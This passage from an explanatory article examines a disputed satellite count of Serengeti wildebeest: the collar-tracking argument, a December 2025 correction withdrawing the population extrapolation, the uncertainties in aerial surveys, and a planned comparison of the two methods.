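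The original paper used tracking collars to argue that the images covered most of the migration. It reported that, over the two years, 48 collared females were inside the surveyed area and two were outside. Even if these numbers were right and the collared animals were a random sample, up to 14% of the herd could have been outside. In the University of Oxford announcement, Duporge cited tracking data as a reason to be confident that most of the herd was in the area.

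In December 2025, the team published a correction that deleted the collar figures from the paper "in the interests of accuracy". The team explained that the count covers only animals visible in the surveyed area when the satellite passed. Because the herd extends beyond that area, they wrote that extrapolating to the whole population is "not justified" and that the count does not show whether earlier estimates were accurate. This removes the basis for the claim that the herd is less than half its accepted size. In September, *Have half of wildebeests in the Serengeti disappeared?* (Tomma, 2025) had already reported biologists' concerns that the satellite might have missed part of the population and that nobody had checked the method against ground counts.

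The aerial figure is also uncertain. Africa Geographic reports that the Tanzania Wildlife Research Institute estimated roughly 1.3 million wildebeest in 2023. Its aircraft flew lines 2.5 kilometres apart over the southern Serengeti after the calving season, and analysts multiplied the average density in the photographs by an area of 4,782 square kilometres. If the herds were bunched together, the estimate would depend heavily on where the lines fell. The two counts were made in different places and seasons, so both could be right for the areas they covered.

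To compare the methods, researchers would have to survey the same area by plane and satellite at the same time. Duporge told Mongabay that the team planned to do this, but that permit problems might force them to use another species, probably rhinos. Rhinos don't gather in herds of thousands, so the error rates would probably not apply to wildebeest.
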